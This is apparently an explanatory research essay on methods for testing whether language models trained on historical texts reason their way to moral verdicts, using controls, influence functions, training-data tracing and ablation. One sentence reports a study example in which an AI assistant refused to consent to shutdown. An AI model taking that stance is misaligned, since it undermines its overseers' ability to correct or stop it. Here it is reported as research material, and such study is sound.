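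A researcher can also ask for reflection without naming any ideals. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) has models write "a private, detailed argument" before scoring a decision from 1 to 7 for moral acceptability. The prompt doesn't specify what makes an argument good. Even this kind of reflection may push answers in a particular direction. Models that had discussed a case with each other were more utilitarian, meaning more willing to accept harm to one person for the benefit of more people.

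### Losing dissent as the main control

Reformers around 1900 campaigned for many causes that later generations rejected, often in the same language they used for causes that won. These losing causes are the main control. If an idealizing prompt only makes the model write like a reformer, it should raise the model's endorsement of losing and winning causes by about the same amount. If the model is instead selecting the better-reasoned views, its endorsement of the winning causes should rise more.

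Eugenic sterilization is a good candidate because many educated people thought it humane and scientific. In 1907, Indiana passed the first law allowing it. The United States Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1927, and later generations condemned them. Alcohol prohibition shared many supporters with women's suffrage, so the two causes produced similar writing. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933. In 1879, Henry George proposed replacing all other taxes with a single tax on the value of land, on the grounds that nobody had made the land. No country adopted the single tax in full.

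Which causes to test depends on the model's cutoff. By 1930 prohibition was American law and the Supreme Court had approved sterilization, so an endorsement of either from talkie would agree with the authorities of the time. TypewriterLM, with a cutoff of 1913, suits these causes better but reasons less well.

Hindsight makes it easy to bias the comparison by accident. A researcher who knows where eugenics led may quote its ugliest passages beside the suffragists' best ones, and a model could then favour suffrage on tone alone. It would be better to take the causes from a source of the period, such as *The Encyclopedia of Social Reform*, which William Bliss published in 1897. The researcher would list every proposal in it that most writers of the day opposed, write all the questions from one template, and only then sort the causes into winners and losers. The sorting also depends on the date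 chosen. Sterilization looked like a winner in 1930 and a loser in 2000, so the researcher should fix the date in advance and report whether another date would change the result.

The winning and losing causes also need to be matched on frequency. For each cause, the researcher would count the passages that argue about it and calculate the share in favour. The campaign for women's votes produced far more text than the case for legalizing homosexual acts, so each needs to be matched with a different losing cause.

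Matching on style is harder, but one option is to sort passages by the kind of argument they make. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) used language models to classify the speaker's stance in 6,531 speeches related to women's suffrage, out of 6.7 million in the parliamentary record, and compared how supporters and opponents reasoned. A similar analysis of speeches on prohibition could show which arguments the two campaigns shared.

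Another measure of style is how improbable a statement is under the model itself. Yakura and colleagues measured this as the average surprisal per token in talkie's base version. It rose from 4.61 to 5.37 when they paired the second half of a sentence with the wrong first half, which means that each token became a bit less than half as probable. A researcher could pair each winning statement with a losing one that has about the same surprisal under talkie, so that neither group is more familiar to the model.

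Even then, most of the winning causes on such a list removed a restriction, while the losing causes of prohibition and sterilization imposed one. A model that always favoured liberty after an idealizing prompt would separate these winners from these losers by that crude rule alone. The losing causes should therefore include some that appealed to liberty, such as the campaign against compulsory vaccination, whose supporters talked about conscience and bodily rights.

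### Causes that haven't clearly lost

Many economists still favour taxing land, so it is unclear whether the single tax belongs among the losing causes. Counting it as one would penalize a model for supporting a view that may be right. Prohibition is more clearly a losing cause, but people who think the ban was a mistake often accept what its supporters said about drink and violence in the home. A narrow question, such as whether the law should forbid the sale of alcohol, avoids most of that disagreement. Rewording will not help with the single tax, so the researcher should report it separately and leave it out of the main score.

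Eugenics raises a different difficulty, because its supporters relied partly on the false claim that poverty and crime ran in families mainly for biological reasons. A model trained on texts up to 1913 could reason well from that claim and still reach the wrong conclusion. Telling it to answer with full information won't help if the correct information isn't in its texts. The researcher could instead ask the model to suppose that such traits are seldom inherited. A model that responds to reasons should then endorse sterilization less often. If its answers don't change, the false claim probably didn't produce the endorsement.

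The comparison is limited because it treats later consensus as a rough guide to which causes had the better reasons. If some losing causes were well argued, a good reasoner would endorse them too, and the comparison would underrate that reasoner.

### Three points out of twenty-five

The following figures are invented. Suppose a model endorses winning causes 30% of the time when asked plainly and 55% of the time after an idealizing prompt. For the losing causes, endorsement rises from 30% to 52%. Economists use a calculation called difference-in-differences for comparisons like this one:

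selection = (55 − 30) − (52 − 30) = 25 − 22 = 3 points

The prompt produced a gain of 25 points for winning causes and 22 points for losing causes, so only 3 points can be attributed to selection. If the researcher had left out the losing causes, they would have reported the full 25-point gain.

Imperfect matching could explain even those 3 points. Suppose the prompt adds 26 points to causes argued for in the language of rights and 16 points to all others, whatever their merits. If nine of ten winning causes and six of ten losing causes used the language of rights, the average gains would be 25 and 22 points. The model would then show the same 3-point difference without doing any selecting. If the proportions were reversed, the mismatch would hide 3 points of real selection.

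The groups also need similar starting points. Suppose the losing causes had started at 10% instead of 30%, and the prompt had multiplied the odds of endorsement by 2.85 in both groups. Endorsement would have risen from 30% to 55% for the winning causes, but only from 10% to 24% for the losing ones. The calculation would then count the 11-point difference between these increases as selection, even though the odds had changed by the same factor.

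Then there is chance. If the researcher collects *n* independent answers in each of the four conditions, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, is:

standard error = √[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ n]

With 400 answers in each condition, the standard error is 4.8 points, so the 95% interval around an estimate of 3 points runs from about −6 to 12. Each condition would need about 3,900 answers for that estimate to be distinguishable from zero.

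Researchers can avoid most of this cost by reading the model's probabilities directly, as La Cava and Tagarelli did. They compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer's label, and rotated the labels among the answers so that a preference for a letter such as A would cancel out. With a base model, a researcher could compare the total probability of approving words such as "just" with that of disapproving words such as "wrong".

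But more answers, or exact probabilities, can't make up for having few causes, because the prompt's effect will vary from cause to cause. Suppose there are ten winning and ten losing causes, and the gains within each group have a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error is then 5.4 points even if the researcher knows the model's probabilities exactly. An experiment of this size could reliably detect an effect of selection only if that effect were about 15 points or more. Detecting a 3-point effect would take well over a hundred causes on each side, and it is hard to imagine anyone matching that many properly.

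Results also vary with the wording of the idealizing prompt. In this invented set, the average over five wordings is still 25 points for the winning causes and 22 for the losing ones.

| Wording | Gain for winning causes | Gain for losing causes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| B | 18 | 22 | −4 |
| C | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| D | 24 | 23 | 1 |
| E | 27 | 21 | 6 |

A researcher who tried all five wordings but published only C would report three times the average effect, and one who used only B would conclude that idealizing makes the model worse. Treating the five as a sample of possible wordings gives an interval from about −3 to 9 points, before allowing for the small number of causes. Researchers should use several wordings and report the results for all of them, because fixing one wording in advance would not prevent the second mistake.

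### Prompts that imitate the idealizing prompt

To help explain a gain, a researcher can also tell the model to speak as a reformer, which should draw out the reform style as strongly as possible. If the idealizing prompt produces nearly the same answers, it may only be drawing out that style too.

A contrarian prompt tells the model that common opinion on a question is mistaken and asks what is true instead. This should raise endorsement of any minority view, good or bad. It also helps to ask about practices that people accepted when the texts were written and still accept now, such as punishing theft. A model that rejects these too is only reversing the usual answer.

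The most useful variant is an idealizing prompt without the period's reform words. To find those words, the researcher can compare how often each word appears in reform writing and in everything else. If "impartial" is four times as common in reform writing, it should be removed, but "careful" can stay if it is equally common in both. A synonym might still lead the model to write like a reformer, so the researcher should test the new prompt before adding a moral question, by having the model continue it a few hundred times and counting how many continuations read like reform literature.

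The invented figures below show how often two imaginary models would endorse winning and losing causes under each prompt.

| Prompt | Model that copies the reform style: winning / losing | Model that selects: winning / losing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Irrelevant opening of the same length | 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% |
| Idealizing prompt | 55% / 52% | 55% / 35% |
| Speak as a reformer | 58% / 57% | 58% / 57% |
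| Contrarian prompt | 46% / 47% | 46% / 47% |
| Idealizing prompt without reform words | 37% / 34% | 53% / 33% |

The selecting model also endorses bad causes when told to speak as a reformer, because a good reasoner can play a part. It differs from the other model in that the idealizing prompt helps mainly the winning causes, even after the reform words are removed. The other model loses 18 of its 25 points without those words.

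### Predicting an opinion without holding it

A model could also favour the winning causes because it can detect which way opinion is moving. Researchers can check for this by asking it to predict what most people will think in fifty years and comparing those forecasts with its own moral verdicts.

Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, tested this kind of forecasting on present-day models, using data from the General Social Survey. In one prompt, Ghenis had GPT-4o act as a social scientist in 2021 and predict the percentage of Americans who would say in 2024 that same-sex relations were not wrong. The prompt included the percentages from six earlier years, the last of which was 62% in 2021. The task doesn't require judging whether same-sex relations are wrong, so a model that strongly disapproved of them could do it just as well.

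GPT-4o predicted 69%, and the survey found 55%. Extending the rise from 2018 to 2021 in a straight line would have given 67%, close to the model's prediction. Some of the apparent fall may come from the survey's switch from in-person interviews to mostly web questionnaires. In a longer test, from 2010 to 2024, GPT-3.5 was off by 6.4 points on average, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. That test is less convincing because the model's training data ran to 2021 and could have included much of the trend.

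Daryani and colleagues found a similar weakness in four models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They compared the models' portrayals of values in 40 countries with survey results from about 1999 to 2023. The models generally placed countries near their latest survey results but several years behind. The models also portrayed change where there had been little, and rarely reproduced cases where a country's values had changed direction.

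Trends that later reversed are the best cases for distinguishing a model that follows trends from one that weighs reasons. In 1913, support for both women's suffrage and prohibition was rising in the United States, so a model that extended the trends would expect both to win. If TypewriterLM predicted that both would win but endorsed only suffrage, its endorsement would need an explanation other than the trend, such as selection or a page about the repeal of prohibition that leaked into its training data.

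Simulating someone's opinion is different from endorsing it. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used a language model to reconstruct American opinion in 2019 and test how far that opinion already contained the later political divide over COVID-19. Such a model can give both a liberal's and a conservative's answer to the same question, so neither answer shows what the model would endorse. Nor does its answer to an idealizing prompt, if it interprets the prompt as a request to play an idealist.

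Forecasting and endorsement may be harder to separate than this suggests. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) predict that an opinion will gain support if it has an "argument advantage", meaning that generally accepted kinds of argument justify it better than they justify the opposing opinion. They made their predictions for the 2020 General Social Survey before its data came out. If their theory is right, weighing arguments is a good way to forecast opinion, and a model's forecasts could resemble its verdicts because both depend on the same arguments.

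A researcher could try to separate a model's moral endorsement from its forecast by adding a fact that matters only to the forecast. Suppose the researcher adds to the prompt that the brewers have just given a million dollars to the campaign against prohibition. This should make a sensible forecaster less confident that prohibition will win, but it doesn't affect whether prohibition is right. If the model's endorsement falls along with its forecast, the model is probably treating the two questions as the same.

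## Tracing a moral answer back to its training texts

Prompting experiments compare a model's answers with each other. A researcher who also has the training texts can look in them for the source of a particular answer. The researcher can search for the same words, search for the same argument in different words, or estimate how much each document raised the probability of the answer.

Suppose a researcher asks a model trained on English texts up to 1850 whether slavery is wrong. It replies, "Slavery is wrong, for it robs the labourer of his hire and dooms his children to the same loss." This answer and its sources below are invented to illustrate how the three methods can point to different texts.

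### Searching for the same words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that searches the entire training data of a modern model, 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches. The system multiplies together the frequencies of the words in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
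3. Retrieve up to ten passages that contain each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their wording matches the question and answer, with rare words counting for more.

In the sample answer, "Slavery is wrong" consists of three common words, so step 2 would probably discard it and keep "robs the labourer of his hire". Suppose that phrase occurs in a sermon that condemns farmers for underpaying their harvesters and never mentions slavery. The model could have derived its verdict by applying a principle about wages to slaves, but it could equally have learned the verdict from an abolitionist and the phrase from the sermon.

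A match shows that the words were available to the model, but OLMoTrace's developers, Liu and colleagues, warn against treating the match as the cause of the answer. In one of their examples, a model solving a competition problem calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the same line of working appears in its training data. The model may have copied the line, but anyone who did the calculation correctly could have written it.

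*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used OLMoTrace on moral answers from a modern model, OLMo-2-32B. Across 26,382 English answers, only about 3.1% of the tokens matched the retrieved training texts word for word. Most matches were in the reasoning rather than the final verdict, and correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training texts about equally. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model was abstracting from varied sources rather than reproducing them. Their figures are good evidence against wholesale copying but much weaker evidence against retrieval, because a model that paraphrased forty pamphlets would also share few word sequences with any of them.

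Small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 it scored at least 30 percentage points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. Each new name split a long match into short ones that many documents shared. Changing "labourer" to "workman" could break up the match for a sentence about slavery in the same way.

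### Searching for the same argument

Semantic search can find some passages that make the same argument in different words. A program gives the answer and each passage a vector, much as word embeddings do for single words, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The researcher takes the passages closest to the answer, and a historian or another language model checks whether each one makes the same argument. For the sample answer, this search might find an abolitionist pamphlet with the line, "The planter keeps all that the negro earns, and claims the infant too." OLMoTrace would have missed the pamphlet because it shares no distinctive phrase with the answer.

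The checking step is necessary because a proslavery reply to that pamphlet would discuss the same things and could have a very similar vector. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found this problem with programming questions in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched about 260 gigabytes of training data for a modern model, Olmo 3, looking for reworded versions of test questions. Even among pairs with very similar vectors, only 60% to 85% were the same problem. The language model they used to check pairs correctly classified at least 96% of those they had labelled as equivalent, and misclassified at most 5.5% of the others.

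The best standard filter for overlapping text removed only 6.5% of the reworded questions that the search had found. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) reports a similar problem and lists 36 test questions for which only a search that allows for changes in wording found overlapping training text. A researcher who finds no word-for-word match for a model's condemnation of slavery therefore can't assume that the model reached it by reasoning.

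Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether reworded material affects answers by giving models further training on reworded versions of half of a set of reasoning puzzles. They mixed these in at 4 per 10,000 training items, the rate they had estimated for real training data. Accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In a separate test, training on passages that were merely similar to the puzzles made hardly any difference. These tests added training to an existing model, so they don't show what a few paraphrased condemnations would do in a corpus of 1850. But the gain from reworded puzzles is a good reason not to assume that such condemnations are too rare to matter.

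### Estimating what each document did

An influence function estimates how the model's answer would have changed if one document had appeared in the training data once more, or once less. The exact way to find out would be to retrain the model for every document, which nobody can afford. The estimate instead uses the finished model:

influence of a document on an answer ≈ ∇log p(answer) · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(document)

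The first term gives how much a small increase in each parameter would change the log-probability of the answer. The last term gives the same for the document, which is the direction training on the document pushes each parameter. *H* measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises when the parameters change, and H⁻¹ reduces the push where that rise is steep. The result is high if training on the document makes the answer more likely.

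For example, a model might have two parameters. Raising the first by one unit adds 2 to the answer's log-probability, and raising the second by one unit subtracts 1. After allowing for resistance, one more copy of a pamphlet would raise the first parameter by 0.03 and the second by 0.01. The extra copy's influence is (2 × 0.03) − (1 × 0.01) = 0.05, which makes the answer about 5% more probable.

Suppose the most influential documents for the sample answer are the abolitionist pamphlet, the harvest sermon, and a notice offering a woman and her children for sale. The notice may have helped the model predict the answer's mention of a slave's children, but it may have had no effect on the verdict. A researcher interested in the verdict should calculate each document's influence on the difference between the log-probabilities of "wrong" and "right" after the words "Slavery is". A text that raises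 both log-probabilities equally would then score zero.

### What influence studies found for facts and arithmetic

The two studies that most shaped this approach date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They scanned at least 10 million passages for most of their analysis. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. But no single passage explained much of an answer, so Grosse and colleagues concluded that the models were drawing on many texts.

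The kind of training text that influenced an answer changed with the size of the model. In one example, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the influential passages shared short phrases with this answer but had little to do with its subject. One was about bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

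Period-trained models are small. If an abolitionist text strongly influences one of the smallest, the reason may be that the text repeats the word "slavery", and the influence may be weak evidence of where the moral view came from.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with mathematical ones. They gave 40 questions of each type to each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The mathematical questions covered simple arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations. They then ranked 5 million training passages by their influence on each answer.

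The 500 most influential passages included the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero, even though the answers to many of the individual steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million passages. The influential passages often showed a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included a passage explaining how to calculate a slope in mathematics or code.

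Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, even when the numbers differed. This was much less true of factual questions. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models were applying procedures they had learned from many examples. They acknowledge that the models may instead have retrieved the mathematical answers from rare documents outside the 5 million that the researchers checked. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and they are probably right.

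### Later evidence on influence

No direct replication of this comparison seems to have appeared since. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) offers related support, finding that a model learned better from ordinary text, code and mathematics if it was first trained on abstract data generated by simple algorithms. This shows that exposure to procedures can help, but the data were not documents in which somebody demonstrates a method. *LUMOS* (2026) sets up a comparison closer to what a moral test needs. It has separate sets of factual and reasoning questions, divided by whether the material was in the training data of OLMo 2, a modern open model.

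The puzzle experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a procedure that works only on a narrow range of problems. The models improved on unseen puzzles from the same set, so they had learned more than the answers, but they mostly did not improve on related tests. A model could similarly learn how abolitionists argue about slavery and produce a new argument in that style, without being able to judge a practice abolitionists never discussed.

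The influence estimates themselves may be unreliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating *H*, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the fact that changing a model's parameters doesn't always change its behaviour.

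Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, got better results with a refined influence method that covered all 160 billion tokens of a model's training data. An ordinary keyword search was much better than this method at finding passages that stated a fact. But when they trained the model for one more step on the retrieved passages, those chosen by influence raised the probability of the correct answer over 2.5 times as much as those found by keyword search.

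So the texts that most influence a model's conclusion don't always state it. But some of the influential passages looked like noise. The most influential passage for the answer that Cadillac was formed in Detroit was an advertisement for a comedy podcast.

### What the pattern would look like for slavery

The contrast between facts and arithmetic gives two predictions for moral answers. If a model retrieves its verdict, texts that condemn slavery should account for most of the influence on "slavery is wrong", as passages containing the answer did for many facts. If it derives the verdict, the influence should come from texts on consent, cruelty, property and equal treatment, most of which don't mention slavery. The invented figures below show how the total positive influence on "wrong" over "right" might divide among texts.

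| Type of text | Model that retrieves | Model that derives |
|---|---|---|
| Condemns slavery | 70% | 10% |
| Discusses consent, cruelty, property or equal treatment, but not slavery | 10% | 55% |
| Describes slavery without judging it | 10% | 25% |
| Everything else | 10% | 10% |

Influence scores would probably look similar for a model that selects the better-reasoned view and a model that retrieves a view, because both start from something already published. The scores could therefore support a claim that a model derived its answer, but they would do little to show whether it selected or retrieved a published one.

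Sorting texts by type, as the table does, also matters because the number of documents that share the influence may not distinguish retrieval from reasoning. Ruis and colleagues found some evidence against the theory that retrieval depends on a few documents and reasoning on many. In the larger model, the top documents held a slightly bigger share of the influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones. They allow that this may be noise, but suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it. Abolitionists repeated their verdict on thousands of pages, so the influence behind a retrieved condemnation could be spread over a great many documents.

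A better test would copy their comparison between questions. The researcher could ask whether slavery is wrong and whether a farmer may keep back a harvester's wages, two questions that share a principle but not a subject. After setting aside every document that mentions slavery, the researcher would check whether the remaining documents have similar influence on both verdicts. Similar influence might only reflect the tone in which sermons condemn many things. A third question, about swearing on Sundays, would help to detect this, since sermons condemned that too, but not because it robbed anyone.

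If the slavery and wages questions shared influences that the swearing question lacked, that would be fairly good evidence that a principle about labour connected them. The researcher would learn little from finding no shared influences, because Ruis and colleagues mostly found no correlation even between different kinds of mathematical problem.

### Premises and verdicts on the same page

Moral texts are harder to sort than mathematical ones. A page of an abolitionist tract may say that every man owns his labour, that the planter takes it by force, and that slavery is therefore a crime. Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. both scored passages of 512 tokens, roughly a printed page, so a high score for this page could come from its premises or its verdict.

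Grosse and colleagues can divide a passage's influence among its tokens, which helps somewhat. But when nearly all the influence came from a few tokens, the passage often seemed irrelevant to the answer, and they couldn't tell whether a calculation error was the cause.

Because the formula works even for documents the model has never seen, the researcher could also write two versions of the page, one without the verdict and one without the premises, and calculate the influence of each. If the premises alone have almost as much influence as the whole page, the model may be connecting them to the verdict on its own. But it may instead have learned that connection from other tracts.

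Word order can distort these scores. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. A tract that says "Slavery is a grievous wrong" might therefore score well for the prompt "Slavery is", while "There is no wrong so grievous as slavery" scores close to zero, even though both condemn slavery equally. The researcher should try several wordings of the question before concluding that abolitionist texts had little influence.

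Influence scores may also miss the sources of very common views. Chang and colleagues found that when a fact was extremely frequent, fewer of the most influential passages stated it. They suggest that the model may learn such facts early, after which further examples hardly change it. If the condemnation of slavery is common enough in a corpus, the tracts that taught it could have low scores by the end of training, and a model that retrieved the view would look like one that derived it. Calculating influence on versions of the model saved earlier in training might reveal the tracts' effect.

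Even a clear result would still be an estimate until someone retrained the model without the texts in question. *Rewriting History* (2025) did this on a small scale by editing documents and retraining OLMo 2 models from early saved versions.

### Models with open training texts

All three methods require access to the training texts, and influence functions also require the model's parameters. TypewriterLM is the most obvious candidate, because its developers released both the model and its 54-billion-token corpus. Its 1913 cutoff is too late for a good test on slavery, but a researcher could trace its answers on interracial marriage or votes for women. Once Liu's book list for Lüshi-1840 is published, others might be able to reassemble the texts and trace an answer about foot-binding.

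The computing and storage needs are manageable for a corpus of this size. OLMoTrace already handles about 85 times as much text. Spiesberger and colleagues took about two days on eight high-end processors to convert their 260 gigabytes into vectors, and TypewriterLM's corpus should be roughly similar in size. Chang and colleagues needed 87 terabytes to store the data for their influence calculations, on a model only slightly larger than TypewriterLM. Scaling that down to TypewriterLM's token count gives about 29 terabytes.

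Checking only a sample to save money, as Ruis and colleagues had to, would be a mistake because the researcher would probably miss most of the relevant texts when a view is rare. Their 2.5 billion tokens would be less than 5% of TypewriterLM's corpus. If the corpus contained 40 passages criticising a practice, a sample of that size would be expected to include about two.

Modern open models are useful for practice. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model released with its training data so that others can trace its chains of reasoning. Researchers could first try all three methods on this model's moral answers and measure how often the methods agree, but the moral test itself requires a period-trained model.

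None of the studies described here traced a moral answer from a period-trained model back to its training texts, and it is unclear whether anyone has. In the closest case, TypewriterLM's developers traced a leak from an answer about the Civil Rights Act to a likely source in the House journal. They were looking for a misdated fact, which is far easier to recognise in a text than the origin of a moral view.

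## Retraining a model without the dissenting texts

Ablation directly tests how much a model's answer depends on particular training texts, which an influence score can only estimate. A researcher removes the texts that condemn a practice such as slavery, trains a new model on the rest, and asks it the same question. If the new model still condemns slavery, the condemnation came from something else in the corpus, perhaps through reasoning, though there are also more ordinary explanations.

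Nobody appears to have published this experiment for a moral view in a model trained on historical texts. But researchers have removed other subjects, including biology, medicine, grammar and parts of chess, from training data and retrained models without them. Those experiments are a good guide to how the moral version would go.

### Finding the passages and taking them out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted models that knew ordinary biology but nothing useful for making biological weapons. They had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on the dangerous topics, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. For the final stage, they also tried a weaker filter, in which a trained classifier reviewed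 the flagged documents and those it approved replaced those it rejected. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the same amount as an unfiltered model.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous topics when they judged each possible answer without seeing the others. Their other knowledge did not noticeably suffer. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

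For slavery, the keyword list would include words such as "emancipation", and a classifier would label the stance of each flagged passage. The choice of replacement text matters more than it did for biology. Abolitionist writing is unusually argumentative, so if shipping news replaced it, the new model would be trained on less moral argument of any kind and might condemn slavery less often for that reason alone. Other sermons and pamphlets would be a better substitute.

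Every reprint of a pamphlet must also be removed, even though scanning errors make each copy slightly different. For the hobby model in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, trained on English texts from before 1900, Constantin (2026) removed duplicates only if they were identical apart from spacing and capital letters, because methods that catch near-copies were too slow and expensive. That is fine for a hobby model, but in an ablation it would leave reprints with different scanning errors in the corpus, and the argument would remain with them.

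### Checking that the arguments are gone

A researcher needs evidence that the retrained model lacks the removed material. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained pairs of models from the same starting parameters, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without a chosen fact or point of grammar. They counted something as learned from the removed text if the full model gave the correct sentence a higher probability than every wrong alternative and the filtered model did not.

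Researchers who applied this check directly to a moral verdict would discard the most interesting result. A model that had derived that slavery is wrong would still prefer "slavery is wrong" to "slavery is right", and the researchers would conclude that the removal had failed. Sindlinger and colleagues note that a model may build up a property by combining other things it has learned, in which case no filter can fully isolate it. They chose facts and grammar partly to avoid this problem.

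It is better to test the retrained model on details that nobody could work out by reasoning, such as the titles of antislavery newspapers or the abolitionist motto "Am I not a man and a brother?" If the model assigns the real motto about the same probability as an invented one of the same length, the abolitionist texts are probably gone. A multiple-choice quiz is riskier because a model can guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on their original four-option test.

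### How deep to cut

The researcher also has to decide how much to remove.

| What comes out | What stays in | Possible sources of a condemnation that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Works by known abolitionists | Law reports, anonymous letters, abolitionists quoted by their opponents | Retrieval from what stayed in, or reasoning |
| Every passage that says slavery is wrong | Moral principles, descriptions of slavery, replies to the missing critics | Reasoning, or a guess at what the critics said |
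| The principles and descriptions as well | Text on other subjects | Leakage, or a habit of condemning things |

Removing texts by known abolitionists is easy but leaves many criticisms of slavery in the training data. In 1772 the English judge Lord Mansfield, in a ruling that freed James Somerset, called slavery so odious that only positive law could support it. Filtering by author would miss law reports containing such rulings, as well as critics' words quoted in defences of slavery, and a model can learn from these fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

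Rathi and Radford's method of removing tokens instead of whole documents is a partial remedy. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on text with the medical content removed. Removing whole documents left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation, while removing individual tokens left it about as good as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. In a historical corpus, the same method could cut an abolitionist's sentence from a planter's tract and keep the rest, or cut the condemnations from a former slave's memoir and keep the account of the plantation, which a model would need to reason about slavery.

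The text around a cut can still reveal what was removed, though. If a tract continues "To this we answer that the slave is better fed than the English labourer", a reader can guess roughly what argument was cut. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans raises this worry about dangerous information. If developers redact it in thousands of places, a model might still infer it by combining the surrounding passages.

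A model can infer from the planter's tract what critics said without concluding that they were right, so the researcher can ask about each separately. If the model can describe the objections to slavery but still defends it, it has reconstructed the dissent without adopting it. If it describes the objections and agrees with them, the result is ambiguous, since it may have reasoned its way to that view or repeated the dissent it reconstructed. The only sure way to avoid this ambiguity is to remove the defenders' replies too, but that leaves hardly any text about whether slavery is right.

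Removing too little text leaves the antislavery conclusion in the corpus, but removing the premises too is worse, because anyone would need them to reach that conclusion. The Book of Exodus, for example, prescribes death for anyone who steals a man and sells him. Abolitionists read this as a condemnation of the slave trade, while defenders said it covered only kidnapping, so it is hard to say whether the verse is a premise or a conclusion. If the researcher cuts it from every Bible, along with the Golden Rule, and the model then defends slavery, we learn nothing about its ability to reason, because it had so little to reason from.

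One way to ease this dilemma is to put the premises back in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer with a scientific abstract at hand but not without it. Their models trained on filtered data did well when the abstract was in the prompt, even though they lacked the knowledge themselves. A researcher could similarly remove a wide range of texts from the training data, then give the model a plain account of how slaves lived and a principle or two, and see what it concludes. The risk is that the researcher's choice of those few sentences leads the model to the expected answer.

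The other way is to remove every statement of a single premise, such as the principle that nobody should suffer for another person's offence. If the original model was using this principle, the retrained model should condemn hereditary slavery less often, but the kidnapping of free people about as often as before. Its answers to both questions should change little if the original was repeating abolitionists whose verdicts are still in the corpus. A fall on only the first question is a more precise prediction than a general fall in condemnation, and is less likely to occur by accident.

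### How condemnation falls as dissent becomes rarer

Removing the dissenting texts in stages shows how a model's condemnation declines as they become rarer, like a dose-response curve in drug research. Removing them all at once gives only a before and an after measurement. In this invented example, the first column gives the share of texts touching on slavery that condemn it, and the other columns give how often three hypothetical models would condemn slavery when asked.

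| Share of dissent | Model that retrieves | Model that derives | Model that selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 1% | 30% | 38% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 34% | 35% |
| 0 | 3% | 31% | 5% |

The retrieving model loses 39 of its 42 points, and the deriving model loses 11, since it too benefits from published arguments. The selecting model looks like the deriving one until the last condemnation is removed, because it can recognise a good argument at one part in a thousand but can't come up with one alone. Testing only the top and bottom rows would therefore make selection look like retrieval.

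What would the curve look like if no selection were going on? The best evidence comes from Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained chess models on records of games but reduced the training signal for one skill, getting the king out of check (that is, out of attack). The moves stayed in the text, but training corrected the model's predictions on only a fraction *f* of the replies to check. For this skill, the odds that the model would choose a legal reply followed a simple rule:

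odds at fraction f = f × odds with all the examples + (1 − f) × odds with none

The same rule worked for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model. It fitted several other skills only after adjustment, so it is far from universal. Removing whole games that contained a check had a similar effect, 78% to 87% as large.

For the retrieving model in the table, the rule predicts a steeper fall. The model would condemn slavery about 14% of the time with a fifth of the dissent left and about 4% with a fiftieth left, instead of 30% and 12%. The rule could serve as a baseline. If a model condemns slavery much more often than the rule predicts when little dissent is left, that may be a sign of selection.

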